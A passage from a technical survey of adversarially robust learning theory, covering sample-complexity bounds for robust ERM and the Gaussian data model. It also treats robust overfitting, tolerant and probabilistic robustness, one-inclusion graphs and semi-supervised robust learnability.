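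If R* is 1% and ε is 0.1%, the second factor is 11,000, compared with 1,000,000 for 1/ε² alone. If R* is zero, the formula gives the realizable rate. Montasser's agnostic method boosts the realizable learner on the largest robustly realizable part of the sample. Its bound has extra logarithmic factors and does not shrink in this way when R* is small.

### What "no extra cost" means

Hanneke and Shaeiri summarize their result as robustness having no additional "distribution-free statistical cost". For every class, the number of examples that robust learning needs for the hardest distribution and perturbation map is within a constant factor of the number that ordinary learning needs for the hardest distribution. On a particular distribution, robust learning may still need many more examples than ordinary learning, and for a particular pair of class and map, it may need far fewer than in the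 worst case.

The guarantee is relative to the best robust risk in H, which can be much higher than the best ordinary risk. In the example of the evenly spread numbers, the threshold 5 has no ordinary error, but every threshold has a robust risk of at least 10%, however much data the learner has.

The learner also has to be improper, since for some classes no proper learner succeeds. It must be given U, because RERM counts robust training errors. It must also run RERM exactly, because the realizable proof relies on every classifier being correct on the whole perturbation set of each example it was trained on. Adversarial training does not guarantee this if its attack misses some harmful inputs.

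### A distribution on which robustness costs more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a result that seems at first to contradict the 2026 theorems. In its model, an input is a list of p numbers. Inputs of one class scatter around a centre θ and those of the other around −θ, with independent Gaussian noise in each coordinate. The adversary may change every coordinate by up to r. At a suitable noise level, one example is enough to learn a classifier with an ordinary error of at most 1%, but the number needed for robust learning grows roughly like r²√p.

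Suppose p = 10,000, each coordinate of the centre is 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The learner uses the coordinates of one example from the first class as weights. It multiplies each coordinate of a new input by its weight, adds the results, and classifies the input by the sign of the total. For a new input from the first class, the total averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so errors are rare.

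With r = 0.25, however, the adversary can shift every coordinate by 0.25 in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. The weights are mostly noise and have an average size of about 4.1, so the total drops by about 10,200 and the predicted label changes for roughly half of all inputs. If the learner knew θ, every weight would have size 1, and the adversary could lower the total by only 2,500. Averaging four examples removes enough noise from the weights to bring the robust error below 1%. With 100 million coordinates and a noise level of 50, one example is still enough for ordinary learning, but the same method needs more than a hundred for robust learning.

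No other method can do much better. Schmidt and colleagues show that below the order of r²√p/log p examples, every learner's expected robust error is close to 1/2, the same as always giving one answer. With so few examples, the best estimate of θ is close to zero in every coordinate, so the adversary can subtract it from inputs of the first class and add it to inputs of the second. The training data then no longer helps to tell the two classes apart. The adversary can do this without seeing the classifier, so a vote offers no protection.

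Linear classifiers of this kind have a VC dimension of p, which explains why both results can be true. At a fixed accuracy, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of examples compare as follows:

| | Gaussian model, fixed r | Hardest distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 1 | p |
| Robust learning | √p | p |

The 2026 theorems concern the right-hand column. The Gaussian model is an easy case for ordinary learning, and the adversary makes it harder, but never harder than the worst case. Montasser and colleagues made the same distinction in 2019, describing the Gaussian result as distribution-specific.

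The need for extra examples can disappear even on similar data. In a second model, Schmidt and colleagues use inputs whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. A linear classifier again needs on the order of √p examples, up to logarithms, to withstand changes comparable to the small bias in each coordinate. But if the classifier first rounds every coordinate to 1 or −1, it undoes any change smaller than 1, and a single example is enough. They also found that adding a rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of images needed for robust training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white. The step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs.

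The extra examples in the Gaussian model do not have to be labelled. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that one labelled example is enough there if the learner also has enough unlabelled ones. The learner can use the unlabelled inputs to find the line through θ and −θ, and the labelled one to decide which end belongs to which class.

### Robust overfitting in practice

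Image classifiers also seem to need more data to become robust. When Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on increasing portions of SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 images of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. Like the Gaussian model, this result is compatible with the 2026 theorems because real images are one particular distribution, and probably far from the hardest.

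Robust overfitting is more puzzling, because it comes from training too long on a fixed set of data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked the robust test error of networks during adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 the error fell to 43.2% and then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Stopping when the error was lowest matched the gains of most newer training methods. Rice and colleagues tried several other remedies, and only adding unlabelled data sometimes did better than early stopping.

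*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes robust overfitting as a central failure mode of adversarial training that early stopping and averaging a network's weights only partly alleviate. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work on CIFAR-10 in which robust accuracy grows with more data and larger models but levels off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images fool humans too. Those images may no longer fit their original labels, but robust risk is still measured against those labels.

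None of this contradicts the theorems, which allow a single RERM to generalize badly and guarantee only that a vote among many will not. The theorems are also of little use for networks of this size. A network with millions of weights typically has a VC dimension in the millions or more, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the bound 60d/n is far above 1. The corresponding bound for ordinary learning is just as uninformative, yet ordinary training works well on the same images. The difference between robust and ordinary training must therefore come from properties of the images, the networks or the training process that worst-case theory leaves out. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists several candidate explanations, including the dynamics of training and limits on what networks can express.

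The theorems suggest an experiment. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether a vote among adversarially trained networks, each trained on a random half of the data, would reduce robust overfitting. The networks could be trained in parallel, but each would have only half as many images to learn from.

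## When proper or simpler learners suffice

The optimal learners of 2026 output a vote among many RERMs. Running a single RERM takes less computation, and its output belongs to H. No proper learner works for every class and perturbation map, but under several conditions one RERM, or something close to it, is enough.

### When the margin areas are simple

A classifier's robust risk is the probability of the union of its error region and its margin area. In 2020, Ashtiani and colleagues proved that RERM works, even in the agnostic setting, whenever the margin areas of the class have a finite VC dimension d_mar of their own. With s = d + d_mar, the sample size is on the order of

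(s log s + log(1/δ))/ε².

The proof bounds the number of robust loss patterns that the classifiers can produce on n examples. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the error regions can pick out at most (en/d)^d different subsets of the examples, and the margin areas at most (en/d_mar)^(d_mar). A classifier's two subsets together determine which examples incur robust loss, so the number of loss patterns is at most the product of these two bounds. This product falls below 2^n once n is on the order of s log s, so the robust loss class has a finite VC dimension and uniform convergence holds.

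For the threshold t and an adversary who can move inputs by 0.5, the margin area is the interval from t − 0.5 to t + 0.5. An interval of fixed length can contain both, either or neither of two nearby points, but it can't contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. So d_mar = 2 and s = 3. For a line in the plane, the margin area is a strip around the line, and in higher dimensions it is a slab between two parallel flat boundaries. Slabs also have finite VC dimension, so the theorem covers halfspaces with balls in the standard norms, where Cullina and colleagues had already proved that RERM works. In the class that defeats proper learners, the margin areas include and exclude centres in every possible pattern, and d_mar is infinite.

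Ashtiani and colleagues expect the condition to hold for most natural classes and perturbation maps. But a natural class alone is not enough. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for linear classifiers whose boundary passes within a fixed distance of the origin, there are perturbation maps for which every proper learner fails.

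Bhattacharjee and colleagues' construction recreates the problem of six centres and fifteen classifiers. For example, suppose the boundary is a line in the plane that must pass within distance 1 of the origin, and a circle of radius 1.02 around the origin is divided into fifteen equal arcs, one for each pair of centres. Every centre has true label 0, and the adversary may move it to any point in the five arcs whose pair includes it. Every allowed line crosses the circle, so every classifier gives label 1 to part of some arc and loses at both centres of that arc's pair. A line at distance 1 cuts off about 23° of the circle, which fits inside one 24° arc. So for each pair, some classifier loses at those two centres and no others, and the learner again has to guess which centres it has not seen. The researchers concede that such perturbation sets are unlikely to occur in practice.

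### When the adversary has few options

If U(x) never has more than k points, the VC dimension of the robust loss class is at most on the order of d log k. A single RERM then needs about d log k/ε examples in the robustly realizable setting and d log k/ε² in the agnostic one, ignoring the δ term and lower-order logarithms.

Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour studied this kind of adversary in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (2018). Their original bound had a factor of k log k instead of log k and applied to a learner that outputs a random mixture of classifiers. The bound for a single RERM follows from a lemma in their later work, which Ashtiani and colleagues used in 2025.

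Suppose a spammer can replace one word of a 200-word message with any of 10,000 others. Then k, the number of possible altered messages, is about 2 million, and log₂ k is about 21. If the spammer can replace three words, k rises to about 10^18, but log₂ k rises only to about 60. A factor of k log k would multiply the sample size by about 42 million even in the one-word case.

### When the learner knows the margin probabilities

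Ashtiani and colleagues also considered a learner with a margin oracle, which returns the exact probability of any classifier's margin area. With this oracle, every class of finite VC dimension is properly learnable in the robustly realizable setting. The learner draws on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε labelled examples, up to a logarithmic factor. It discards every classifier that mislabels one of them, then every classifier whose margin area has positive probability. The classifier with zero robust risk survives both steps. Every survivor has an ordinary error of at most ε and a margin area of probability zero, so its robust risk is at most ε.

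In the six-centre class, suppose only x₁ to x₄ can occur. Then the only classifier whose margin area has zero probability is the one that loses at x₅ and x₆, so a learner can use the oracle to identify the perfect classifier without labels. Unlabelled examples cannot always replace the oracle. In the impossibility construction, all the centres have the same label, so labels carry no information, and proper learners would also fail with any fixed number of unlabelled examples. But if d_mar is finite, about d_mar/ε unlabelled examples are enough, and the number of labelled examples stays at about d/ε.

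Without robust realizability, knowing the margin probabilities may not help, even if the learner also knows every classifier's ordinary error. Ashtiani and colleagues prove this with seven inputs, all with true label 0, and a class of two classifiers. The last two columns give two possible distributions of the inputs:

| Input | Adversary's options | h₁ | h₂ | P₁ | P₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₁, x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
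| x₂ | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| x₃ | x₂, x₃ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| x₄ | x₄, x₅ | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| x₅ | x₄, x₅, x₆ | 0 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| x₆ | x₅, x₆ | 0 | 1 | 1/6 | 0 |
| x₇ | x₇ | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The error region of h₁ is {x₂, x₃}. Its margin area is {x₁, x₂}, because x₃ can only become x₂, which h₁ labels the same way. For h₂, the error region is {x₅, x₆} and the margin area is {x₄, x₅}. All four sets have probability 1/3 under both distributions.

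The robust risks differ because the sets overlap by different amounts. Under P₁, both sets of h₁ get all their probability from x₂, so their union also has probability 1/3. The sets of h₂ overlap only at x₅, which has probability 1/6, so their union has probability 1/2. Under P₂, the two risks are swapped. A learner given only the error and margin probabilities cannot determine which classifier is better, and choosing the wrong one increases the robust risk by 1/6.

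With only seven inputs, a modest labelled sample would settle the matter. The example shows only that the learner must also estimate the overlap, which depends on the labels. The problem remains in a variant with eight inputs, even though one classifier in the class has zero ordinary error and another has zero margin probability. The oracle method needs a single classifier with both properties.

### Competing against a slightly stronger adversary

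The radius r of a perturbation ball is usually somewhat arbitrary, so Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023) proposed a weaker goal in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*. The adversary can move test inputs by up to r, but the learner only has to come within ε of the best robust risk in H against an adversary who can move them by up to (1 + γ)r. The tolerance parameter γ is positive and typically small.

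Their simplest learner, perturb-and-smooth, resembles methods that practitioners already use. It replaces each training input with a random point from the ball of radius (1 + γ)r around it and runs ordinary ERM on the result. To classify a test input z, it outputs the ERM classifier's majority label over the ball of radius γr around z.

The proof compares volumes. If the adversary moves x to z, the small ball around z lies inside the large ball around x and fills a fraction (γ/(1 + γ))^p of it, where p is the number of dimensions. For the majority at z to be wrong, the ERM classifier must be wrong on at least half of the small ball, and therefore on at least half that fraction of the large one. Enough perturbed training data makes this rare, provided some classifier in H makes no errors on the large balls. The method needs roughly (1 + 1/γ)^p times as many samples as ordinary learning. With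 γ = 0.1, this factor is 121 in two dimensions and about 26 billion in ten.

Without tolerance, perturb-and-smooth can fail even on the number line. Suppose half of the inputs are at −1 with label 1 and half are at 1 with label 0, and the adversary can move each by any distance less than 1. Only a threshold at exactly 0 is robust, and ERM on randomly perturbed points chooses it with probability zero. Any other threshold between −1 and 1 has a robust risk of 1/2.

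Ashtiani and colleagues avoided the exponential factor in 2023 with a more complicated learner based on boosting and sample compression. In 2025, they found a simpler one, RERM-and-Smooth. It runs a single RERM against the balls of radius (1 + γ)r and then smooths the result over balls of radius γr. In the tolerantly realizable case, where some member of H is perfect against the larger balls, the sample size is on the order of

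(d log d + d·p·log(1 + 1/γ) + log(1/δ))/ε,

up to logarithmic factors. For γ = 0.1 and p = 10, p·log₂(1 + 1/γ) is about 35, compared with the earlier factor of 26 billion.

The proof replaces each large ball with a finite set of test points such that any classifier in H that is wrong on a substantial share of the ball is wrong on at least one test point. Standard VC theory guarantees that such a set exists, with a size proportional to d and inversely proportional to that share. The bound for adversaries with k options then applies to the test points. If RERM is right on all of them, it is right on more than half of every relevant small ball, so smoothing gives the correct label. The learner doesn't need to construct the test points, because a classifier that is right on the whole ball is also right on them.

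For the agnostic setting, Ashtiani and colleagues use a grid. RERM checks only the grid points within (1 + γ)r of each training input, and the final classifier gives every input the label of its nearest grid point. Suppose r = 0.5 and γ = 0.2 on the number line, with grid points at the multiples of 0.2. RERM then checks at most seven points per example, and a threshold at 5.07 moves to 5.1 in the final classifier. In the plane, a straight boundary becomes a staircase close to the original line.

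Ashtiani and colleagues call these learners "almost proper". The final smoothing step is sometimes necessary, because every fully proper learner fails on their prime-number construction, whatever the tolerance. The classifiers in that construction err only at isolated points, which have no volume, so smoothing removes the errors.

Smoothing is unnecessary if the class has no such points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call a class regular if, for some fixed radius, every input lies in a ball of that radius on which the classifier gives only one label. Halfspaces are regular, as are classes whose boundaries are smooth and never bend too sharply. For regular classes, a proper learner succeeds with arbitrary perturbation sets if the benchmark adversary can go a distance γ beyond those sets. The learner enlarges every perturbation set by a random distance of up to γ and runs RERM. The best training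 risk rises with the enlargement but stays between 0 and 1, so for most distances, enlarging the sets slightly more barely changes it. The sample size is on the order of d·p/ε², times a logarithm that involves γ and the largest diameter of a perturbation set.

This result covers the lines and arcs described earlier, partly because tolerance weakens the benchmark. If γ = 0.01, every allowed line comes within γ of at least two arcs. Each line therefore incurs a loss at three or more of the six centres, at least one of which can occur. The lowest benchmark risk rises from 0 to at least 1/4, so the learner no longer has to find the one perfect classifier.

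A tolerant guarantee can be worthless even when some threshold is perfectly robust. Suppose half of the inputs are at 4.45 with label 0 and half are at 5.55 with label 1. The threshold 5 makes no errors against an adversary who can move inputs by 0.5. With γ = 0.2, however, the guarantee compares the learner with the best threshold against an adversary who can move them by 0.6. Every threshold has a risk of at least 1/2 against that adversary, so the guarantee allows the learner a robust risk of 1/2.

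When Ashtiani and colleagues introduced tolerance, its main advantage was a sample size linear in d, whereas the best general bound without it could be exponential. Tolerance no longer has that advantage, because learning without it needs on the order of d/ε examples, whatever γ and p are. Hanneke and Shaeiri point this out when they describe their result as the zero-tolerance case. For d = 10, p = 10 and γ = 0.1, the bound for RERM-and-Smooth is about 38 times as large as d/ε, ignoring constants and further logarithms.

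Tolerance still allows a simpler learner. RERM-and-Smooth trains one classifier, while the sparse version of bagging trains on the order of d*, which can be thousands when d = 10. Perturb-and-smooth needs only ordinary training, but its sample size limits the guarantee to low dimensions. Both smoothing learners need some extra computation at prediction time to estimate the majority label from random points near each test input.

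### When one classifier can stand in for a vote

Another way to get a proper learner is to run the bagging algorithm and then replace its vote with a member of H. The projection number k_p measures how well this can work. It is the smallest whole number k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of classifiers from H, some member of H agrees with their majority wherever fewer than a fraction 1/k of them dissent.

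For thresholds, k_p = 2, because a majority vote among thresholds is equivalent to their median. For intervals, including the empty one, k_p = 3. The majority vote of the intervals from 0 to 2, from 1 to 5 and from 4 to 6 has a gap between 2 and 4, so it is not an interval, which rules out 2. The value 3 works because if two points each lie in more than two-thirds of the intervals, then more than a third of the intervals contain both points and everything between them. No point between them can then have more than two-thirds of the votes for label 0, so a single interval can match the majority label wherever more than two-thirds of the intervals agree.

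In the robustly realizable setting, Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that a proper learner needs at most on the order of

(k_p·d·log k_p + log(1/δ))/ε

examples, for every perturbation map. If the replacement classifier errs at an altered input, at least 1/k_p of the voters trained without that example must err there too. The counting argument for bagging still works with this smaller share in place of one-half, and it bounds the number of leave-one-out mistakes by the order of k_p·d·log k_p. Even without an adversary, this improves on an earlier bound that was proportional to k_p².

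Any class on which proper learners fail must have an infinite projection number. The six-centre class has k_p = 15, because in a vote among all fifteen classifiers, only one disagrees with the majority at each private point, but every classifier in the class has private points. Larger groups of centres have more classifiers, so k_p is infinite for the combined class. It is also infinite for the lines that must pass near the origin. A vote among many such lines, spaced evenly around the origin, can label a whole circle 0 with very few lines disagreeing at any point, but every allowed line labels part of that circle 1.

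### When most perturbations are enough

Another relaxation, probabilistic robustness, changes the loss so that an example counts as an error only if the classifier mislabels more than a fraction ρ of its perturbations, measured by a fixed distribution over the perturbation set. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents it as a balance between average-case and worst-case performance. Under this loss, every classifier in the six-centre class has zero risk when the perturbation sets are ordinary balls with the uniform distribution, because a private point has no volume.

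Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, prove that this does not remove the obstacle to proper learning. For every 0 ≤ ρ < 1, there is a class with d = 1 that no proper learner can learn, even with ordinary balls and the uniform distribution. For ρ = 10%, all the classifiers in their construction mislabel the same 10% of the ball around each centre. A classifier that is meant to have loss 1 at a centre also mislabels a tiny region of its own there, which raises the mislabelled share to just above 10% and the loss from 0 to 1.

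The jump in the loss causes the difficulty. If the loss rises gradually with the share of mislabelled perturbations, for instance as that share divided by ρ and capped at 1, a proper learner that minimizes the average training loss succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension. This works because the share is an average over ways of altering the input. Ordinary learning theory applies to each fixed way, and averaging preserves its guarantee. The learner needs on the order of d/(ρ²ε²) samples, up to logarithms and the term for δ.

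The same idea yields a guarantee for RERM, with a similar sample size. Raman and colleagues consider the examples on which RERM mislabels more than a fraction ρ of the perturbations. They prove that the share of these examples exceeds the lowest worst-case robust risk in H by at most ε. Running RERM does not require knowing the distribution over perturbations. But the required sample grows quickly as ρ shrinks, because its size includes a factor of 1/ρ², which is 10,000 at ρ = 1%.

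An adversary who can search may still find the mislabelled 1%. Smoothing can correct such errors if some tolerance is allowed, but the share it can correct depends heavily on the dimension. In the plane with γ = 0.5, the small ball fills a ninth of the large one, so a classifier that is wrong on at most 5% of the large ball becomes correct throughout the ball of radius r once smoothed. In ten dimensions with γ = 0.1, the classifier could be wrong on only about one part in 50 billion of the large ball.

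## Which pairs of class and perturbation map are learnable

Every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, whatever the perturbation map. Some classes of infinite VC dimension are also robustly learnable, even though they are not learnable in the ordinary setting. A powerful adversary can make robust learning of such a class easy because it rules out most of the classifiers that the learner would otherwise have to match.

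In an extreme case, H contains every classifier on an infinite input space, and U(x) is that whole space for every x. H can label any set of inputs in every way, so d is infinite. But the adversary can turn any input into any other, so a classifier that uses both labels can be made to err on every example. The robustly realizable setting assumes that some classifier has zero robust risk, so that classifier must be constant. All unperturbed inputs then have the same label, which the learner can read from a single example.

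Montasser and colleagues gave this example in 2019. *Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) gives a more natural one. Inputs have infinitely many features, H consists of the halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, and the adversary can change every feature except the first k. If a halfspace gives weight to any feature the adversary can change, the adversary can make it misclassify every example. The learner can therefore drop those features and learn a halfspace in k dimensions, which takes on the order of k examples at a fixed accuracy.

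Both classes are unlearnable when U(x) = {x}, so an exact condition for robust learnability must depend on both H and U.

### Learners that know the map only locally

RERM, adversarial training and the bagging learners of 2026 use U only to look up the perturbation sets of their training examples. Montasser and colleagues call such learners local, and they prove that there are learnable pairs that no local learner can learn.

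The inputs come in triples aₙ, bₙ, zₙ, for n = 1, 2, 3, …. Every classifier in H labels aₙ as 1 and bₙ as 0, but H contains every possible labelling of the points zₙ. For each triple, a coin flip decides in advance which of aₙ and bₙ the adversary can turn into zₙ. The points zₙ never occur as unperturbed inputs.

A learner that knows the whole map needs no training data. If zₙ arrives and only aₙ can become zₙ, the label must be 1. A local learner knows the outcome of the coin flip only for triples in its sample. Suppose the honest inputs are spread evenly over 3m triples and the learner has m examples. Then at least two-thirds of the triples are missing from the sample. For each of these, the learner's label for zₙ is wrong with probability 1/2, and a wrong label causes a robust error on one of the two honest inputs. The expected robust risk is therefore at least 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6.

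This does not conflict with the success of bagging, because d is infinite here. But a learner that works for every learnable pair has to take into account which honest inputs a given test input could have come from.

### The one-inclusion graph

The general learner builds on a tool from ordinary learning, the one-inclusion graph, which David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1994. Take the points 2, 5 and 8 and the class of thresholds. Four labellings are possible, and an edge joins any two that differ at a single point:

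000 — 001 — 011 — 111

Suppose the learner knows that 2 has label 0 and 8 has label 1, and must predict the label of 5. The candidate labellings of 2, 5 and 8 are 001 and 011, which share an edge. The learner gives every edge a direction in advance, and predicts the label that 5 has in the labelling this edge points to.

A labelling's out-degree is the number of edges leaving it. If that labelling is the true one, its out-degree equals the number of mistakes the learner makes when predicting each point from the other two. Pointing every edge towards the labelling with fewer 1s keeps all out-degrees at 1 or less. This amounts to setting the threshold at the smallest training example labelled 1. Haussler and colleagues proved that the edges can always be directed so that every out-degree is at most d, so n − 1 examples give an expected error of at most d/n.

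This method fails against an adversary. The learner sees an altered input z instead of x, and the graph depends on the test point, so two alterations of the same x can lead to different graphs and different answers. The adversary succeeds if any one of those answers is wrong.

### The global graph

Montasser and colleagues therefore use one graph that does not depend on the test point. Its vertices are the labelled samples of size n on which some member of H makes no robust error. Two samples share an edge if they have n − 1 examples in common and their remaining examples have opposite labels and overlapping perturbation sets. Each point z in the overlap gives a separate edge.

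For thresholds and an adversary who can move inputs by 0.5, these two samples are neighbours:

- 2 with label 0, 8 with label 1, and 4.8 with label 0
- 2 with label 0, 8 with label 1, and 5.4 with label 1

The adversary can move either 4.8 or 5.4 to 5.1. A learner trained on the two shared examples cannot tell whether a test input of 5.1 was originally 4.8 or 5.4, so it must decide which sample to favour. The direction of the edge for 5.1 represents that decision.

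The adversarial out-degree of a sample is the number of its examples that have at least one outgoing edge. Multiple outgoing edges from the same example count once, because the adversary needs only one successful perturbation to cause an error on that example.

Any choice of edge directions gives a learner. The learner takes n − 1 training examples and the test input z, and lists every honest example that could have produced z and that forms a valid sample together with the training data. If all these candidates have the same label, it answers with that label. Otherwise, an edge for z joins each sample containing a candidate with one label to each sample containing a candidate with the other. The learner then looks for a candidate whose sample has all its edges for z pointing toward it, and answers with that candidate's label. Two candidates with opposite labels cannot both qualify, because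 the edge between their samples has only one direction. If no candidate qualifies, the learner answers 1.

If the true example has no outgoing edges, this rule labels every z in U(x) correctly. The number of leave-one-out mistakes is therefore at most the adversarial out-degree, and the expected robust risk is at most the largest adversarial out-degree divided by n. For the thresholds, let b be the smallest shared example with label 1, and point the edge for z towards label 1 only if z is at least b − 0.5. Then only the smallest example with label 1 in a sample can have outgoing edges, so the expected robust risk is at most 1/n.

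The best choice of directions gives a nearly optimal learner for every pair. With 2n − 1 examples, its worst-case expected robust risk is at most four times the lowest that any learner can achieve with n. The proof turns an arbitrary learner A into a choice of directions. For each sample of size 2n, A is trained on n random draws from it. If A usually withstands the adversary on an example missing from its draws, that example's edges point inward. This rule never points an edge both ways, because neighbouring samples differ in only one example. When the draws miss that example, A gets the same training data from either sample, and it cannot usually give z both labels. A good learner therefore yields low out-degrees, and the best choice of directions does at least as well.

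The graph usually has infinitely many vertices, so this learner establishes what is possible and is not a practical algorithm.

### The dimension of a pair

The same graph gives the exact condition for learnability. Let dim(H, U) be the largest n for which the graph on samples of size n has a finite subgraph in which, however the edges are directed, some sample has adversarial out-degree at least n/3. If there is no largest n, the dimension is infinite.

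It becomes infinite if the triples are changed slightly so that the adversary can turn both aₙ and bₙ into zₙ. Choosing one honest input from each of n triples gives 2^n possible samples. Each sample has n neighbours, one for each triple in which the choice could differ. Every edge leaves exactly one of its two ends, so the average out-degree is n/2, and some sample must have at least that out-degree. This holds for every n. No learner succeeds, because it would have to find out separately for each triple whether aₙ or bₙ occurs.

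The next table compares this dimension with d and with D, the VC dimension of the robust loss class, which governs whether uniform convergence holds:

| Class and map | d | D | dim(H, U) | Robustly learnable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The class that defeats every proper learner | 1 | infinite | finite | yes |
| All classifiers, U(x) = the whole space | infinite | 1 | 1 | yes, from one example |
| Triples, only one of aₙ and bₙ can become zₙ | infinite | infinite | 0 | yes, from no examples |
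| Triples, both can become zₙ | infinite | infinite | infinite | no |

A pair is learnable if d or D is finite, but the third pair is learnable even though both are infinite. Montasser and colleagues prove that a pair is robustly learnable exactly when dim(H, U) is finite. In the realizable setting, the required sample size is at least on the order of dim(H, U)/ε. It is at most on the order of dim(H, U)/ε times a squared logarithm, plus log(1/δ)/ε. To prove the upper bound, they take n just above the dimension, where some choice of directions keeps the risk at 1/3 or less, and then use boosting to reduce the risk to ε.

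In the agnostic setting, their upper bound is on the order of dim(H, U)/ε², again up to logarithms. Their lower bound is the one from the realizable setting, which is smaller by a factor of about 1/ε.

### One conjecture proved, another open

In 2022, the best general bound on dim(H, U) in terms of the VC dimension was of order d·d*, up to logarithms. Montasser and colleagues conjectured a bound of order d, and Montasser proved it in 2026. The leave-one-out bound of Hanneke and Shaeiri also implies this bound, with an explicit constant. To show this, we train their vote on the n − 1 examples that two neighbouring samples share, and point the edge for z towards the sample that agrees with the vote's label for z. A sample then has outgoing edges only for those of its examples on which the vote fails when they are left out of training, and there are at most 60d of these. The adversarial out-degree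 therefore cannot reach n/3 once n exceeds 180d.

This settles the worst case over perturbation maps. For a fixed pair, dim(H, U) determines the realizable sample size only up to logarithms, and checking it requires considering every choice of directions for the graph's edges. Montasser and colleagues proposed a simpler quantity, the full-degree dimension. It is the largest n for which the graph has a finite part in which every sample has an edge at each of its n examples. When U(x) = {x}, it equals the VC dimension. They conjectured that, at a fixed accuracy and confidence, this dimension determines the sample size of every pair up to constant factors. Hanneke and Shaeiri list the conjecture as open.

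An older candidate is the robust shattering dimension, RS_U, which Montasser and colleagues defined in 2019. It is the largest number of altered inputs that behave like the points zₙ in the last row of the table. Each could have come from an honest input with label 1 or from one with label 0, and for every choice of origins, some member of H makes no robust error. Learning requires at least on the order of RS_U/ε examples. The 2022 paper conjectures that RS_U can stay bounded while dim(H, U) grows without limit, in which case this lower bound would be far below the number of examples needed.

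### How many of the examples need labels

In the last row of the table, the labels add no information, since every aₙ has label 1 and every bₙ has label 0. Suppose there are 1,000 triples, a coin flip decides which honest input of each triple can occur, and the 1,000 chosen inputs are equally likely. After 1,000 examples, about 37% of the triples have not appeared in the sample. The learner has to guess on these and is wrong on half of them, so its expected robust risk is about 18%. It needs more inputs to lower this risk, but they can be unlabelled.

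Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022) showed in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* that a dimension called VC_U governs the number of labels needed when unlabelled inputs are plentiful. VC_U is the largest number of inputs for which H can produce every pattern of labels while giving each input's whole perturbation set a single label. It is at most RS_U, which is at most d. In the example with 1,000 triples, RS_U is 1,000 but VC_U is 0, because no perturbation set can be all 1 under one classifier and all 0 under another. For halfspaces on inputs of length at most 1, with an adversary who can move them by γ, VC_U is about 1/γ². With γ = 0.1, that is about 100, even if the inputs have a million features and d exceeds a million.

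The reason is easiest to see when the learner knows which honest inputs can occur. In the robustly realizable setting, it can then discard every classifier whose label changes within the perturbation set of any such input, much as it could with the margin oracle. The remaining classifiers have VC dimension at most VC_U on the honest inputs, so ordinary learning among them takes on the order of (VC_U + log(1/δ))/ε labels.

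When the learner has only a sample of unlabelled inputs, Attias and colleagues use four steps:

1. Replace each classifier in H by a partial one, which gives no answer on inputs in its margin area. Missing answers count as errors. The VC dimension of these partial classifiers is VC_U.
2. Learn from the labelled examples a classifier h₁ with an ordinary error of at most ε/3. This takes on the order of VC_U/ε labels, up to logarithms and the term for δ.
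3. Use h₁ to label the unlabelled inputs.
4. Run an agnostic robust learner on the result, and output its classifier h₂.

The first classifier, h₁, may be easy to attack, so it only supplies labels. The perfect classifier in H has robust risk at most ε/3 under those labels, since it incurs loss only where h₁ is wrong. The agnostic learner adds at most ε/3, and returning to the true labels adds at most ε/3 more, so the total is at most ε.

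In 2022, the last step used on the order of d·d*/ε unlabelled inputs, up to logarithmic factors. The agnostic learner of Hanneke and Shaeiri reduces this to the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε, because the best robust risk is already as small as ε/3.

The reduction in labels has no upper limit, because RS_U can be arbitrarily large even when VC_U is 0. Ordinary learning has no comparable worst-case gap. But the total amount of data does not shrink. Unless the learner knows the input distribution, it needs at least on the order of RS_U/ε examples, counting both labelled and unlabelled ones.

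The method has also lost part of its original advantage. Attias and colleagues noted that even a simpler version, with about d labels, improved exponentially on the supervised bound of the time. Supervised learning has been known since 2026 to need only about d labels too, so the method now saves labels only where VC_U is well below what supervised learning of that pair requires.

In the agnostic setting, the learner can no longer discard classifiers that change their label within a perturbation set, because the best classifier in H may do so. If that classifier has robust risk η, the four steps guarantee only a robust risk of at most 3η + ε, using on the order of VC_U/ε² labels. The classifier h₁ can have an error of about η, so the best classifier's robust risk under the labels from h₁ can reach 2η, and switching back to the true labels adds another η.

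Reaching η + ε takes at least on the order of RS_U/ε² labels, even if the learner knows the distribution of the inputs exactly. Attias and colleagues also prove that, for some pairs, a learner with only on the order of VC_U labels cannot guarantee any multiple of η below 3/2. They leave open which factor between 3/2 and 3 is the best possible.

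## What the learner must be able to compute or ask

Sample sizes of order d/ε assume that the learner can run RERM exactly, which requires knowing every alteration the adversary could make to each training example. Theorists treat such a routine as an oracle, a black box that the learner can call but not inspect, and count the calls. A learner with a weaker oracle needs more calls, and for some classes no finite number is enough. The counts exclude the running time of each call.

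### How many times the learner must run RERM

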